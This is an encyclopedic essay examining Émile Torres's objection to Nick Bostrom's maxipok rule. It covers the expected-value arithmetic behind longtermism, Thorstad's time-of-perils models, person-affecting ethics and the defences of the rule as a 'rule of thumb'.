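# Torres's objection to Bostrom's maxipok rule

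## The maxipok rule and the argument behind it

Maxipok is a rule of thumb for moral action that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Under it, anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, based the rule on how many people might live in the future. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas who writes about human extinction, objects that the rule makes the needs and deaths of people alive today count for almost nothing. Torres once held a similar view, longtermism, according to which improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in strong versions, the overriding one. In the Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, they call themself a former longtermist who had published a book defending the idea.

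An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The category excludes any harm, however large, from which humanity as a whole could eventually recover. Bostrom's examples of excluded harms include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, both of which he calls extremely horrible. The argument for the rule also uses expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives.

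### Three versions of the rule

Bostrom (2002) introduced maxipok in the last section of *Existential Risks*, after a long list of the risks to humanity. The rule is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids "existential disaster". Bostrom thought that the combined probability of the risks was substantial (he called any figure below 25% misguided) and that the loss would be enormous. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole.

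*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) contains the boldest form of the idea, though not the word maxipok. Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should care more about developing technology safely than quickly, even though delay forfeits an enormous number of potential lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, every second of delay in settling them would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone can affect last years or decades, so arriving late loses very little compared with never arriving. Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would outweigh a delay of ten million years (the figure may reflect that ten million years is one percent of a billion). He concluded that for "standard utilitarians",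 priority "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk, and that the imperative to maximize expected utility can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!"

That conclusion assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it and whenever they live. In Bostrom's own account, existential risk has a different priority on a person-affecting view, which counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Suppose nobody now alive will last long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies. Extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of some six billion lives (the population at the time). Bostrom placed that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should treat existential risk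 as very important but not as completely dominating. He also argued that some living people might survive to share in the cosmic future, for instance through life extension, and that even a 1% chance of this could carry huge expected value. But a person-affecting utilitarian would then have to weigh safety against speed, because people who die of old age while waiting gain nothing.

The version that critics usually quote comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It narrows his 2002 rule for "moral action" to "impersonal moral action", meaning action that flows from concern for the total good of humanity apart from any tie, promise or duty to particular people. Bostrom also added the words "premature" and "desirable" to the definition of existential risk, so a civilization that dies out after realizing much of its potential no longer counts as a failure.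 In both papers, he calls maxipok a rule of thumb without absolute validity. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, also limit their restatement of the rule to anyone "pursuing the impartial good".

### From the size of the future to the rule

In his 2013 derivation, Bostrom assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value and that these values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that the value of a life of given quality and length does not depend on when it occurs, or on whether the person already exists or will exist only as a result of future choices. He presents these assumptions as a simplification that could be relaxed, and does not defend them against rival theories.

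Bostrom then estimates how many lives are at stake. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. If biological humans spread through the accessible universe, they could live at least 10³⁴ years in total. If future minds run mainly on computers, the lower bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

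The first calculation uses the smallest of these numbers, 10¹⁶ lives. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying that by 10¹⁶ gives 10⁸, or 100 million, lives. Bostrom states this result as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

The second calculation uses the computer estimate. Bostrom gives the figure of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. He then imagines cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives. The paper instead gives a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10¹¹ times 10⁹, or 10²⁰. From Bostrom's own inputs, the printed figure is too small by a factor of ten billion, so correcting it strengthens his conclusion.

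Bostrom then draws a much more sweeping claim from the two sums. He says one might argue that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk is worth more than the certain provision of any "ordinary" good, such as saving a billion lives. On the Earth-bound estimate, a cut of 10⁻⁸ is worth only 100 million lives, and the cut would have to be ten times larger to equal a billion lives saved for certain. The sweeping claim therefore needs one of the cosmic estimates. Bostrom adds that saving a billion people would also raise or lower the total amount of existential risk, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves.

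The last step is to turn these comparisons into a policy. If the expected loss from existential catastrophe is so much larger than anything else in the calculation, an agent can choose the option that makes catastrophe least likely instead of computing the full expected value of each one. Maxipok is a shortcut of this kind. It should select roughly the same actions as expected-value reasoning as long as differences in the probability of catastrophe far outweigh every other difference between the options. In a note, Bostrom concedes that theories that add up value in this way have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances, and he sets these problems aside.

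### Maxipok and maximin

Maxipok gives very different advice from maximin, the similarly named principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose a government can fund either a national festival or a programme that lowers the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%. Extinction remains the worst case under both options, but the festival makes the time before it more pleasant. Maximin therefore favours the festival, while maxipok favours the programme because it makes extinction less likely. Bostrom's own illustration is a collapse of the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. Because nobody can rule such things out, maximin implies that everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow. This argument need not apply to John Rawls's separate principle of the same name, which concerns the prospects of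 the worst-off classes in a society.

In 2002 Bostrom also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule". To satisfice is to accept whatever is good enough rather than seek the best. He did not explain the remark, but it fits the structure of the rule, which divides outcomes into okay and not okay and ranks a splendid future no higher than an adequate one. The agent still maximizes the probability of an okay outcome, which is presumably why Bostrom wrote "a kind of". The remark is missing from the 2013 version.

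### What the arithmetic depends on

Both of Bostrom's calculations assume that averting a catastrophe secures the future, but a civilization that survives this century must also survive the next. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examined how accounting for these later risks affects the value of risk reduction. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits the basic model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

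In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and almost a thousand at 0.1%. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries' risk unchanged, the probability of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything expected after it, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. A 10% cut in this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk started at 20% or at 0.1%, and eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*.

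In his first sum, Bostrom assumes an Earth-bound future with a billion lives per century and counts 10¹⁶ lives in total. With a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century would add only five centuries in expectation, or five billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes the same point in a different way. Bostrom's multiplication is valid if the 10⁻⁸ is a cut in cumulative risk, the chance that catastrophe strikes at least once in ten million centuries. But for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average less than about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. This seemingly tiny improvement would therefore require cutting the risk per century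 by a factor of around a hundred thousand and keeping it that low.

Reducing risk is worth somewhat more if later centuries are better than this one, but its value is still not astronomical. If value grows in proportion to time, cutting a starting risk of 20% by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth four and a half times as much as the present century.

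A defender of Bostrom has a better reply, which is that risk will not stay constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, a name that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is passing through a dangerous period after which risk drops to a low level for good. Bostrom gives reasons to expect something like this. Once there are many self-sustaining space colonies, no disaster confined to one planet can kill everyone. A civilization at technological maturity, his term for capabilities close to the maximum feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, would have few dangerous technologies left to discover. It would also be superintelligent or have superintelligent advice, and so foresee danger better. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk on this hypothesis, starting from 20% per century during the dangerous period:

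| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

(Thorstad's text gives the figure of 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.) This defence works only if the period of danger is short and almost no risk remains afterwards. If risk fell to zero after two centuries and Earth stayed habitable for Bostrom's ten million centuries, the same formula would again give the cut a very large value, about 160,000 centuries.

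Thorstad doubts that this will happen. Those who think risk is high now usually blame new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. He thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser is not detailed enough to support such a steep fall in risk. He does not address the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, an argument that overlaps with Bostrom's appeal to superintelligence.

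An expected-value calculation also doesn't require anyone to believe the hypothesis. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that to cancel out the value of a vast future, one must hold that the chance of ever getting risk close to zero is itself close to zero, which seems very hard to justify. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give human survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability. Thorstad has granted part of this, saying in an online discussion that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time-of-perils scenario yields astronomical value.

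How much this concedes depends on which of Bostrom's futures is considered. For the Earth-bound one, a millionth of 160,000 centuries is 0.16 of a century, hardly more than the constant-risk model gives anyway. For the future with 10⁵² lives, a millionth is still 10⁴⁶ lives. The constant-risk model therefore seriously weakens the calculation that Bostrom presents as conservative, but has much less effect on the extravagant one, where the argument depends on whether a tiny chance of an enormous future should govern what people do.

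In the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres mainly objects that longtermists reduce morality to "an abstract numbers game", and in particular that they see no fundamental moral difference between saving people who exist and bringing new people into existence. This is one of the assumptions Bostrom made before calculating anything, and Thorstad grants it for the sake of argument. Torres quotes Bostrom's second sum, including the printed comparison, without disputing the arithmetic, and would still object if risk fell to zero two centuries from now and every exponent in the 2013 paper were right.

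## Torres's argument that the rule sets present people aside

Torres has made this objection in essays, interviews and a short book, though never as a formal argument. Its premises are roughly these:

1. If the future could hold astronomically many lives, a tiny cut in existential risk outweighs any non-existential good.
2. Money and effort are limited.
3. So people who follow maxipok will direct both away from poverty, disease and most of the harm that climate change does.
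4. A rule with that result is morally wrong.

Torres takes premise 1 from Bostrom but does not believe it. They use it to show what Bostrom's theory of value implies, and conclude from that implication that the theory is mistaken.

Bostrom has endorsed a conditional form of the premise. In a 2012 interview excerpted in Little Green Footballs' *We’re Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction*, he said that if future generations matter in proportion to their numbers, reducing existential risk has far more utility than "pretty much anything else that you could do". In a longer excerpt, *mankind is underestimating risk* (2012), he says that even a very small reduction in this risk will tend to outweigh eliminating poverty or curing malaria. Torres mostly disputes the moral view in Bostrom's condition, that future generations matter in proportion to their numbers.

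### The two buttons

Torres's clearest illustration, in Current Affairs, uses a calculation from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They calculate that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be as valuable as saving a million lives. Torres imagines them facing two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other makes it very slightly more likely that the 10¹⁴ unborn people come to exist. Torres says Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin, because the two options are equally good by their own calculation.

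The arithmetic is right (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶), but Torres leaves out that extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. With eight billion people on Earth, the second button's 10⁻⁸ cut in the probability of extinction saves 80 of them in expectation. Someone who gave the unborn no weight would therefore still see some value in the second button, but would value the first 12,500 times as much.

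The size of the reduction in risk also matters. Lowering the risk of imminent extinction by 0.0125 percentage points would save a million living people in expectation, and lowering it by a whole percentage point would save 80 million. Defenders of longtermism often say that Bostrom chose reductions measured in billionths to make a philosophical point, and that good policy could reduce the risk by far more. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Bostrom's institute, put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If such figures are roughly right, people alive today have much to gain from reducing the risk, and the choice Torres describes is rarely so stark.

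A rough calculation can test Torres's contrast between AI safety and mosquito nets. Torres cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that every $100 spent on making superintelligent AI safe does as much good as saving a trillion lives, if 10²⁴ people are still to come. Dividing a trillion by 10²⁴ gives a cut in risk of 10⁻¹² per $100, or one in 100,000 for $1 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, that $1 billion saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is a good price, but mosquito nets probably save lives for less. So if we leave out the unborn, AI safety is no longer better by many orders of magnitude. The two are fairly close, and mosquito nets may well do more good per dollar.

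Torres also misreports one of Bostrom's estimates, reporting 10⁵⁴ years of experience as 10⁵⁴ conscious beings. The error makes the future population a hundred times larger than Bostrom's estimate but does not affect the argument.

### Where the money would go

The best support for premise 3 is a passage in Bostrom's 2013 paper, where he writes that unrestricted altruism is too rare to waste on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". If making humanity safer from existential catastrophe does many orders of magnitude more good than the alternatives, he writes, altruists would do well to focus on that. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose case for giving to the global poor helped inspire the effective altruism movement, objected to the wording in a 2015 book. In Current Affairs, Torres quotes Singer's remark that to describe donations to the global poor in this way "is harsh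 language". Bostrom doesn't name any projects in the sentence, so Singer and Torres inferred that he meant poverty relief. They seem to have read him correctly, given what he told his interviewer about poverty and malaria.

Bostrom's remark that saving a billion lives would matter more for its effect on existential risk than for the lives themselves is calmer in tone, but it may support Torres's argument more, because it implies that even when the rule recommends helping people now, the main reason has little to do with them. Torres finds the same pattern in a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who suggested that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Beckstead reasoned that people in rich countries innovate more and are more productive, so saving them has larger effects on the future.

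Other things are far from equal, since a donation goes much further in a poor country, and Beckstead himself gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on a graduate student's income. Torres replies that a theory with this implication has gone wrong even if circumstances stop anyone from acting on it. They compare it to a theory that permits killing babies in principle and forbids it only for contingent reasons. This reply seems too quick if it is an objection to counting indirect effects at all. A health service that vaccinates nurses first in a pandemic also ranks people by what they can do for others, and few would call this monstrous. Bostrom's accounting differs in making the indirect effects so large that a person's own need hardly affects the result.

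Climate change is Torres's main example. In 2020 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on existential risk, told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself. Bostrom had listed "moderate global warming" in 2002 among the risks that humanity could endure, and Ord later gave climate change a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing existential catastrophe, against 1 in 10 for AI. Torres objects to giving ordinary warming low priority on the grounds that it isn't an existential risk, though they do not claim that it would meet Bostrom's definition of one. The people of the Maldives may lose their country, heat in South Asia may pass what a human body can survive, and 18 million people in Bangladesh may have to move by 2050. Yet Greaves and MacAskill write that effects over the first hundred or even thousand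 years can often serve as "little more than tie-breakers".

One reply to Torres is that maxipok need not lead to neglect of the climate, because warming could raise existential risk indirectly, for example by making war between great powers more likely or by making it harder for civilization to recover from a collapse. If those effects are large, maxipok itself favours spending on climate. The people of Bangladesh would then get their sea walls, though Torres could still object to building them for the sake of reducing existential risk.

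The other reply is that longtermists are mostly advising on where the next dollar should go. Around 2021, philanthropists were giving between $5 billion and $9 billion a year to climate work, and governments and companies were spending hundreds of billions more, while longtermist causes received about $200 million. Someone could reasonably send the next dollar to the smaller field and also want society to spend much more on climate change. This is a good defence of what longtermist donors were doing at the time, but a weaker defence of maxipok, which Bostrom did not limit to the next dollar. A government that applied the rule to its whole budget would keep moving money into reducing existential risk until further spending there achieved less than other spending did. With 10⁵² lives in the calculation, it would have to move a very large amount before reaching that point.

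Defenders also point out that longtermists pay for mosquito nets themselves. By 2021, members of Giving What We Can, whose early members included Beckstead, had donated more than $240 million, mostly to charities working in lower-income countries. Torres replies that the criticism is of an idea, not the conduct of the people who hold it, and adds that money and attention in effective altruism have been moving from poverty towards longtermism. In a 2023 Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres said that the movement had $46.1 billion in committed funding before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. That total covered all of the movement's causes, not just longtermism.

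Torres is right that the donations do not show that the theory is right. Someone who believes that a dollar spent on existential risk does a billion times more good, and still buys mosquito nets, is presumably acting on some other value, such as a sense of duty to people in need. But the donations do count against the prediction that people who accept the theory will abandon the poor.

### "Mere ripples" and the "small misstep"

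Torres accuses longtermists of both neglecting and trivializing suffering, and the evidence for the two charges is different. A hospital that sends its only surgeon to a patient with a ruptured artery neglects the patient with a broken leg, but nobody there has to think a broken leg is trivial. In the online discussion of Torres's 2021 mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, a commenter called AlexHT made much the same point, that smaller things can still be bad and important when something else is bigger.

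The mini-book's title comes from a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper where he explains why people handle existential risks badly. He says our instincts and institutions developed by trial and error through disasters that happened many times, and he lists car accidents, Chernobyl, both world wars, smallpox and AIDS. He writes that these were tragic for those affected, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He adds that they have not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or settled the long-term fate of the species.

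This is defensible as a statement about proportions. Torres puts civilian deaths in the Second World War at 40 million, which is about 0.04% of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. But a proportion is an odd measure of an atrocity, because the same deaths would count for less the more people had lived before them. Earlier in the paper, Bostrom says that calling a risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". He also notes that a disaster humanity survives may still be terminal for a persecuted ethnic group, which suggests that he did not think the Holocaust trivial.

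The second phrase, which is more jarring, comes from *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), which describes the breakdown of global civilization as a setback from which humanity could potentially recover, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". The phrase plays on Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon, and critics were bound to quote it. Torres quotes it without the next sentence, in which Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe is different in kind from a "mere" collapse, though "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Defenders regard the omission as a serious misrepresentation. The same chapter contains Bostrom's comparison of warming with economic growth, in which he grants that the losses would be "a huge harm" in absolute terms but says that other influences on growth this century will swamp them.

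Torres has responded that the words "unimaginably bad" play virtually no role in Bostrom's thought, whereas "existential risk" and "maxipok" play a large one. This is a fair description of the rule. Under maxipok, a collapse matters only for how it changes the probability of an okay outcome, whether it kills seven billion people or seventy. Bostrom's sentence is about attitudes and doesn't change the ranking of priorities. So the quotations are poor evidence that he regards mass death as trivial, but the charge that his rule neglects it doesn't depend on them.

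### People who never come to exist

Torres's argument depends most on the premise that people who never come to exist lose nothing, which the list above does not include. This premise is Torres's reason for thinking that Bostrom's theory is wrong.

Bostrom assumes that the value of a life doesn't depend on whether the person already exists. Singer has pointed out that, on this assumption, no more value is lost when someone dies than when a child is never conceived, if the quality and duration of the lives are the same. In practice the durations differ, which makes the implication stranger. If a person who dies at forty loses forty years, and a child who is never conceived would have had eighty, the failure to conceive is the greater loss, leaving aside the grief of friends and other side effects.

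Torres finds this absurd. They contrast a best friend dying with a merely possible person, whom they call Jack, never being born. Jack cannot starve, regret anything or be afraid, and nobody mourns the billions of people whose parents never met. Defenders have asked Torres to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. The defenders say the loss would go beyond the disappointment of the living, because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres denies that there would be any further loss.

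Torres still cares about the future and agrees that people living in 5,000 years should not have to deal with our nuclear waste, but rejects a duty to make sure that such people are born. One of Torres's examples blurs this distinction by offering a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting ten billion of the 10²³ people who could one day live in the Virgo Supercluster. If those ten billion will exist whatever we do, their claim to help looks as good as anyone's, and preferring the present billion needs some other justification, such as greater certainty of success. Torres's principle applies only if the ten billion would exist because of the choice.

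There is a serious case for the principle. Harming someone normally means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and a person who is never conceived cannot be worse off. Torres also mentions T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a merely possible person cannot reject anything. More generally, Torres objects that the total view treats people as interchangeable containers for value, as though they existed for the sake of wellbeing, when wellbeing matters because it is good for people.

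The first difficulty arises with climate change, the case Torres relies on. A large change in energy policy alters where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. After a century or two, almost nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. Suppose the policy was to keep burning coal, and it left those people with hard lives that were still worth living. They are no worse off than they would have been, because under the other policy they would never have existed. On a person-affecting view, therefore, the distant damage does not make the outcome worse, though harm to people already alive still counts. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Torres can avoid it by saying that the people alive in 2200 should live well, whoever they are.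 That principle is attractive, but it goes beyond the idea that an outcome can be bad only if it is worse for somebody.

Another problem is that most people think it wrong to conceive a child who is certain to live in constant agony, which is hard to explain if merely possible people give us no reasons. Torres can reply that someone would suffer if that child were born, whereas no one suffers if a happy child is never born. But almost every happy life contains some pain. If that pain counts against creating the person and the happiness counts for nothing, it would be better for nobody to have children. To avoid this conclusion, Torres would have to say that the good in a life can cancel the bad but can't be a reason to create that life.

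John Broome, a philosopher and economist, found a problem with the idea that adding a happy person is neutral. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If "neutral" means "equally good", then having the child is exactly as good as having no child, whichever of the two lives the child has. The two lives must then be equally good, which is false, since one is better for the child. A defender of neutrality has to say instead that having a child and not having one are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. This position is possible, but it makes it much harder to add up the effects of any policy that changes the population.

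Torres has acknowledged the problems with person-affecting views, but the total view has notorious problems too. It implies that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. A natural compromise is to give creating a happy life some value, but much less than saving one. This works well in the two-button example. If creating a life is worth a hundredth of saving one, the second button is worth about 10,000 lives and the first is worth a million.

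The compromise is useless against the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's 2013 paper. The smallest cut in risk he considers there yields 10³⁰ expected lives. For that cut to be worth less than saving a billion people, creating a life would have to be worth less than 10⁻²¹ times as much as saving one. No one who thinks a new happy life has any real value would set it that low. If the values add up, Torres needs the weight on creating a life to be zero, or so close to zero that the difference is hard to explain. Otherwise, Torres has to deny that values add up in this way, for example by capping how much good extra lives can do.

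Another defence is to base longtermism on other grounds, which would avoid the dispute. Ord appeals to obligations to past generations, who began projects that only later ones can finish, and to virtues that a civilization might have or lack. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi make the stronger claim that many different moral views entail strong longtermism, and that it requires neither utilitarianism nor the total view. For reasons like Ord's, people who share Torres's view of Jack can still regard extinction as a terrible loss beyond the deaths it involves.

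However, Ord's reasons do not grow in proportion to the number of future people. A debt to our ancestors is hardly 10³⁸ times greater if our descendants could number 10⁵² instead of 10¹⁴. Someone moved by such a debt would have to weigh it against other serious duties, such as fighting malaria, and might sometimes choose malaria. Accepting this means giving up premise 1 and the kind of priority that Torres attacks. Appealing to Ord's reasons also defends a broader view than the one Torres says they are criticizing. In the discussion of *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, they called their target "Bostromism" and named total utilitarianism as one of its two main ingredients. Whether or not Bostrom accepts that description of his ethics, his 2013 calculations add up lives without regard to whether the people already exist, and Ord's reasons cannot replace that assumption.

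## Whether "rule of thumb" answers the objection

Someone could accept Bostrom's way of adding up lives without following maxipok in every case, because Bostrom limits the rule. In the 2013 paper, he calls it "at best" a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion, meaning one that holds unless something stronger counts against it. He says it is not absolutely valid, since there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He also offers it only as an aid to setting priorities when acting out of impersonal concern.

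In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism, Bostrom (2014) repeated the disclaimer and added that maxipok "will not always give you the right answer". But the exceptions he gave have little to do with Torres's complaint. One was a future so hellish that avoiding it would justify a slightly higher risk of ordinary existential catastrophe. The other was a change in the course of civilization too small to count as a catastrophe. Both concern the long-term future, so neither would help someone dying of malaria this year.

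Bostrom has also made much stronger statements. In a 2013 paper he wrote that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. Near the end of the paper he says that, given certain assumptions, making the right decision simplifies to following maxipok. These statements are consistent with the disclaimer, because the assumptions are the ones about adding up lives, which he doesn't claim to have proved. But they make it hard to tell how much he concedes in the disclaimer.

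Taken literally, maxipok gives the probability of an okay outcome lexical priority, so no other gain could make up for any reduction in it. A government would have to let a billion people die rather than accept a one-in-a-trillion increase in existential risk. Bostrom clearly rejects this. He could mean that people should weigh existential risk against other goods, or that maxipok covers only the part of a person's effort that goes to impersonal altruism. The two readings lead to very different replies to Torres.

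### Weighing existential risk against other goods

Suppose that 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the Earth-bound estimate from 2013. Saving a billion people is then worth as much as reducing existential risk by 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁶, or 10⁻⁷, which is one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. A policy that saves a billion people is therefore better than one that lowers existential risk only if the difference in risk is smaller than that. Under the literal rule, saving the billion could only break a tie. Giving up the rule's absolute status does change some choices, but only where the policies differ in risk by far less than anyone can estimate. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives, the threshold falls to 10⁻⁴¹.

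Even that small exemption may never apply, because on Bostrom's view the side effects of saving a billion people, good or bad, almost certainly outweigh the lives saved. If saving them raised existential risk by 2 × 10⁻⁷, the expected loss would be two billion lives, and saving them would do more harm than good by this calculation, which is a more disturbing implication than neglect.

In the 2014 talk, Bostrom takes this kind of uncertainty seriously. He tentatively lists preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes among the things that look good, where "medium" includes disasters that could bring down civilization. But he says even this isn't obvious, because a smaller disaster might lead people to adopt better safeguards. Within the utilitarian framework he is exploring, the deaths in such a disaster don't settle whether preventing it is good overall, though he isn't recommending disasters.

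The threshold depends heavily on the size of the future. With Thorstad's constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth only about five billion lives. Saving a billion people would then outweigh any cut in this century's risk short of eliminating it. Present people do much better under this calculation, but only because the expected future is smaller, not because maxipok is a "rule of thumb".

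In the talk, Bostrom suggests a way of weighing moral theories in which the largest number doesn't automatically decide the outcome. People who are unsure which theory is right should imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Consider someone who gives total utilitarianism a 1% chance of being right and is otherwise sure that only existing people matter. If they multiply that 1% by 10¹⁶ lives, 10¹⁴ lives are still at stake, so saving a billion people outweighs a change in risk only if the change is smaller than 10⁻⁵. In the parliament, total utilitarianism would instead have one seat in a hundred.

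This is probably the best answer to Torres in Bostrom's work, because it gives his "other moral ends" some power. But it does so by making maxipok the programme of one party. Torres's objection still applies to anyone who is nearly certain of total utilitarianism, and to anyone who uses maxipok alone to decide how to help humanity.

### A rule for part of a person's effort

Bostrom's wording fits the narrower reading well. He proposes maxipok for "such impersonal moral action" and complains that unrestricted altruism is scarce, which suggests that he means the rule to guide how a limited supply of altruism is used. In 2014 he also described someone who is part egoist and part altruist, and said they might follow the egoistic part more while their altruistic reasoning remains unstable.

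Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year, has two children and gives $3,000 to charity. On this reading, maxipok applies only to the $3,000 and to any spare time she gives to the world at large. She can buy her daughter's asthma medicine without asking how it affects humanity's long-term future. She should also keep her promise to drive a neighbour to hospital, and she owes her patients proper care because they are her patients. The reading therefore protects many of people's ordinary obligations to each other, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks maxipok would have parents neglect their children.

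It does much less for the people Torres has in mind. A stranger with malaria has no special tie to the nurse, so any help she gives him comes out of the same $3,000 as her giving to reduce existential risk. On Bostrom's figures, strangers alive today nearly always lose out to future ones. In 2002 he even suggested reshaping popular morality to give people who work on global safety more credit "compared to other philanthropies".

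Climate change may be an exception. If rich countries caused the flooding in Bangladesh, they arguably owe its people compensation. Maxipok would not apply to that debt, which would be owed to particular people, because the rule covers only impersonal altruism. This argument is harder to make for malaria, where the case for helping usually rests on need.

Bostrom also does not say how large the impersonal part of a life should be. For a strict utilitarian, it covers everything, because even a promise or family tie matters only for its effects on total wellbeing. The narrower reading is therefore useful only to people who already think that morality includes more than total wellbeing.

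### "For standard utilitarians"

Torres quoted the 2003 line in which Bostrom makes reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but left out its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom's defenders say the omission turned a conclusion about utilitarianism into his own advice to everyone. They add that he was exploring the theory without endorsing it, and that he is not a consequentialist, meaning someone who judges acts only by their consequences.

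Torres replies that their objection is to the view Bostrom sets out, not to Bostrom, and that Peter Singer discusses "Bostrom's view" in the same way. Torres also doubts that the papers defenders cite show Bostrom rejecting consequentialism, and says that people can be consequentialists while denying it. They argue that, in any case, the argument from astronomical numbers depends mostly on total utilitarianism.

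The defenders are right that the words missing from the quotation matter, especially since Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for person-affecting utilitarians in the same paper. He keeps the condition in his 2013 paper, whose abstract describes maxipok as a strongly action-guiding principle "for utilitarian concerns". He also says in that paper that the priority of existential risk may vary substantially between moral theories.

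Restoring the words does little to weaken Torres's main argument, though. To argue that a theory is mistaken because of its implications, Torres needs only the claim that the theory has them, and Bostrom says it does. The restored words do more to weaken the suggestion that Bostrom himself ranks present suffering so low. They also leave open how many longtermists accept the theory without reservation, which matters if the worry is about what longtermists will do.

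### Whether a heuristic can be false

In 2026, a defender of maxipok offered a different defence in response to MacAskill and Assadi's criticism. The defender argued that maxipok is a heuristic, or practical shortcut, so it cannot be true or false and should be judged by how often it guides people well compared with other heuristics. A stronger claim, that nearly all impartial consequentialists should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle, can be false, and the defender thought that some of Bostrom's writing supports it.

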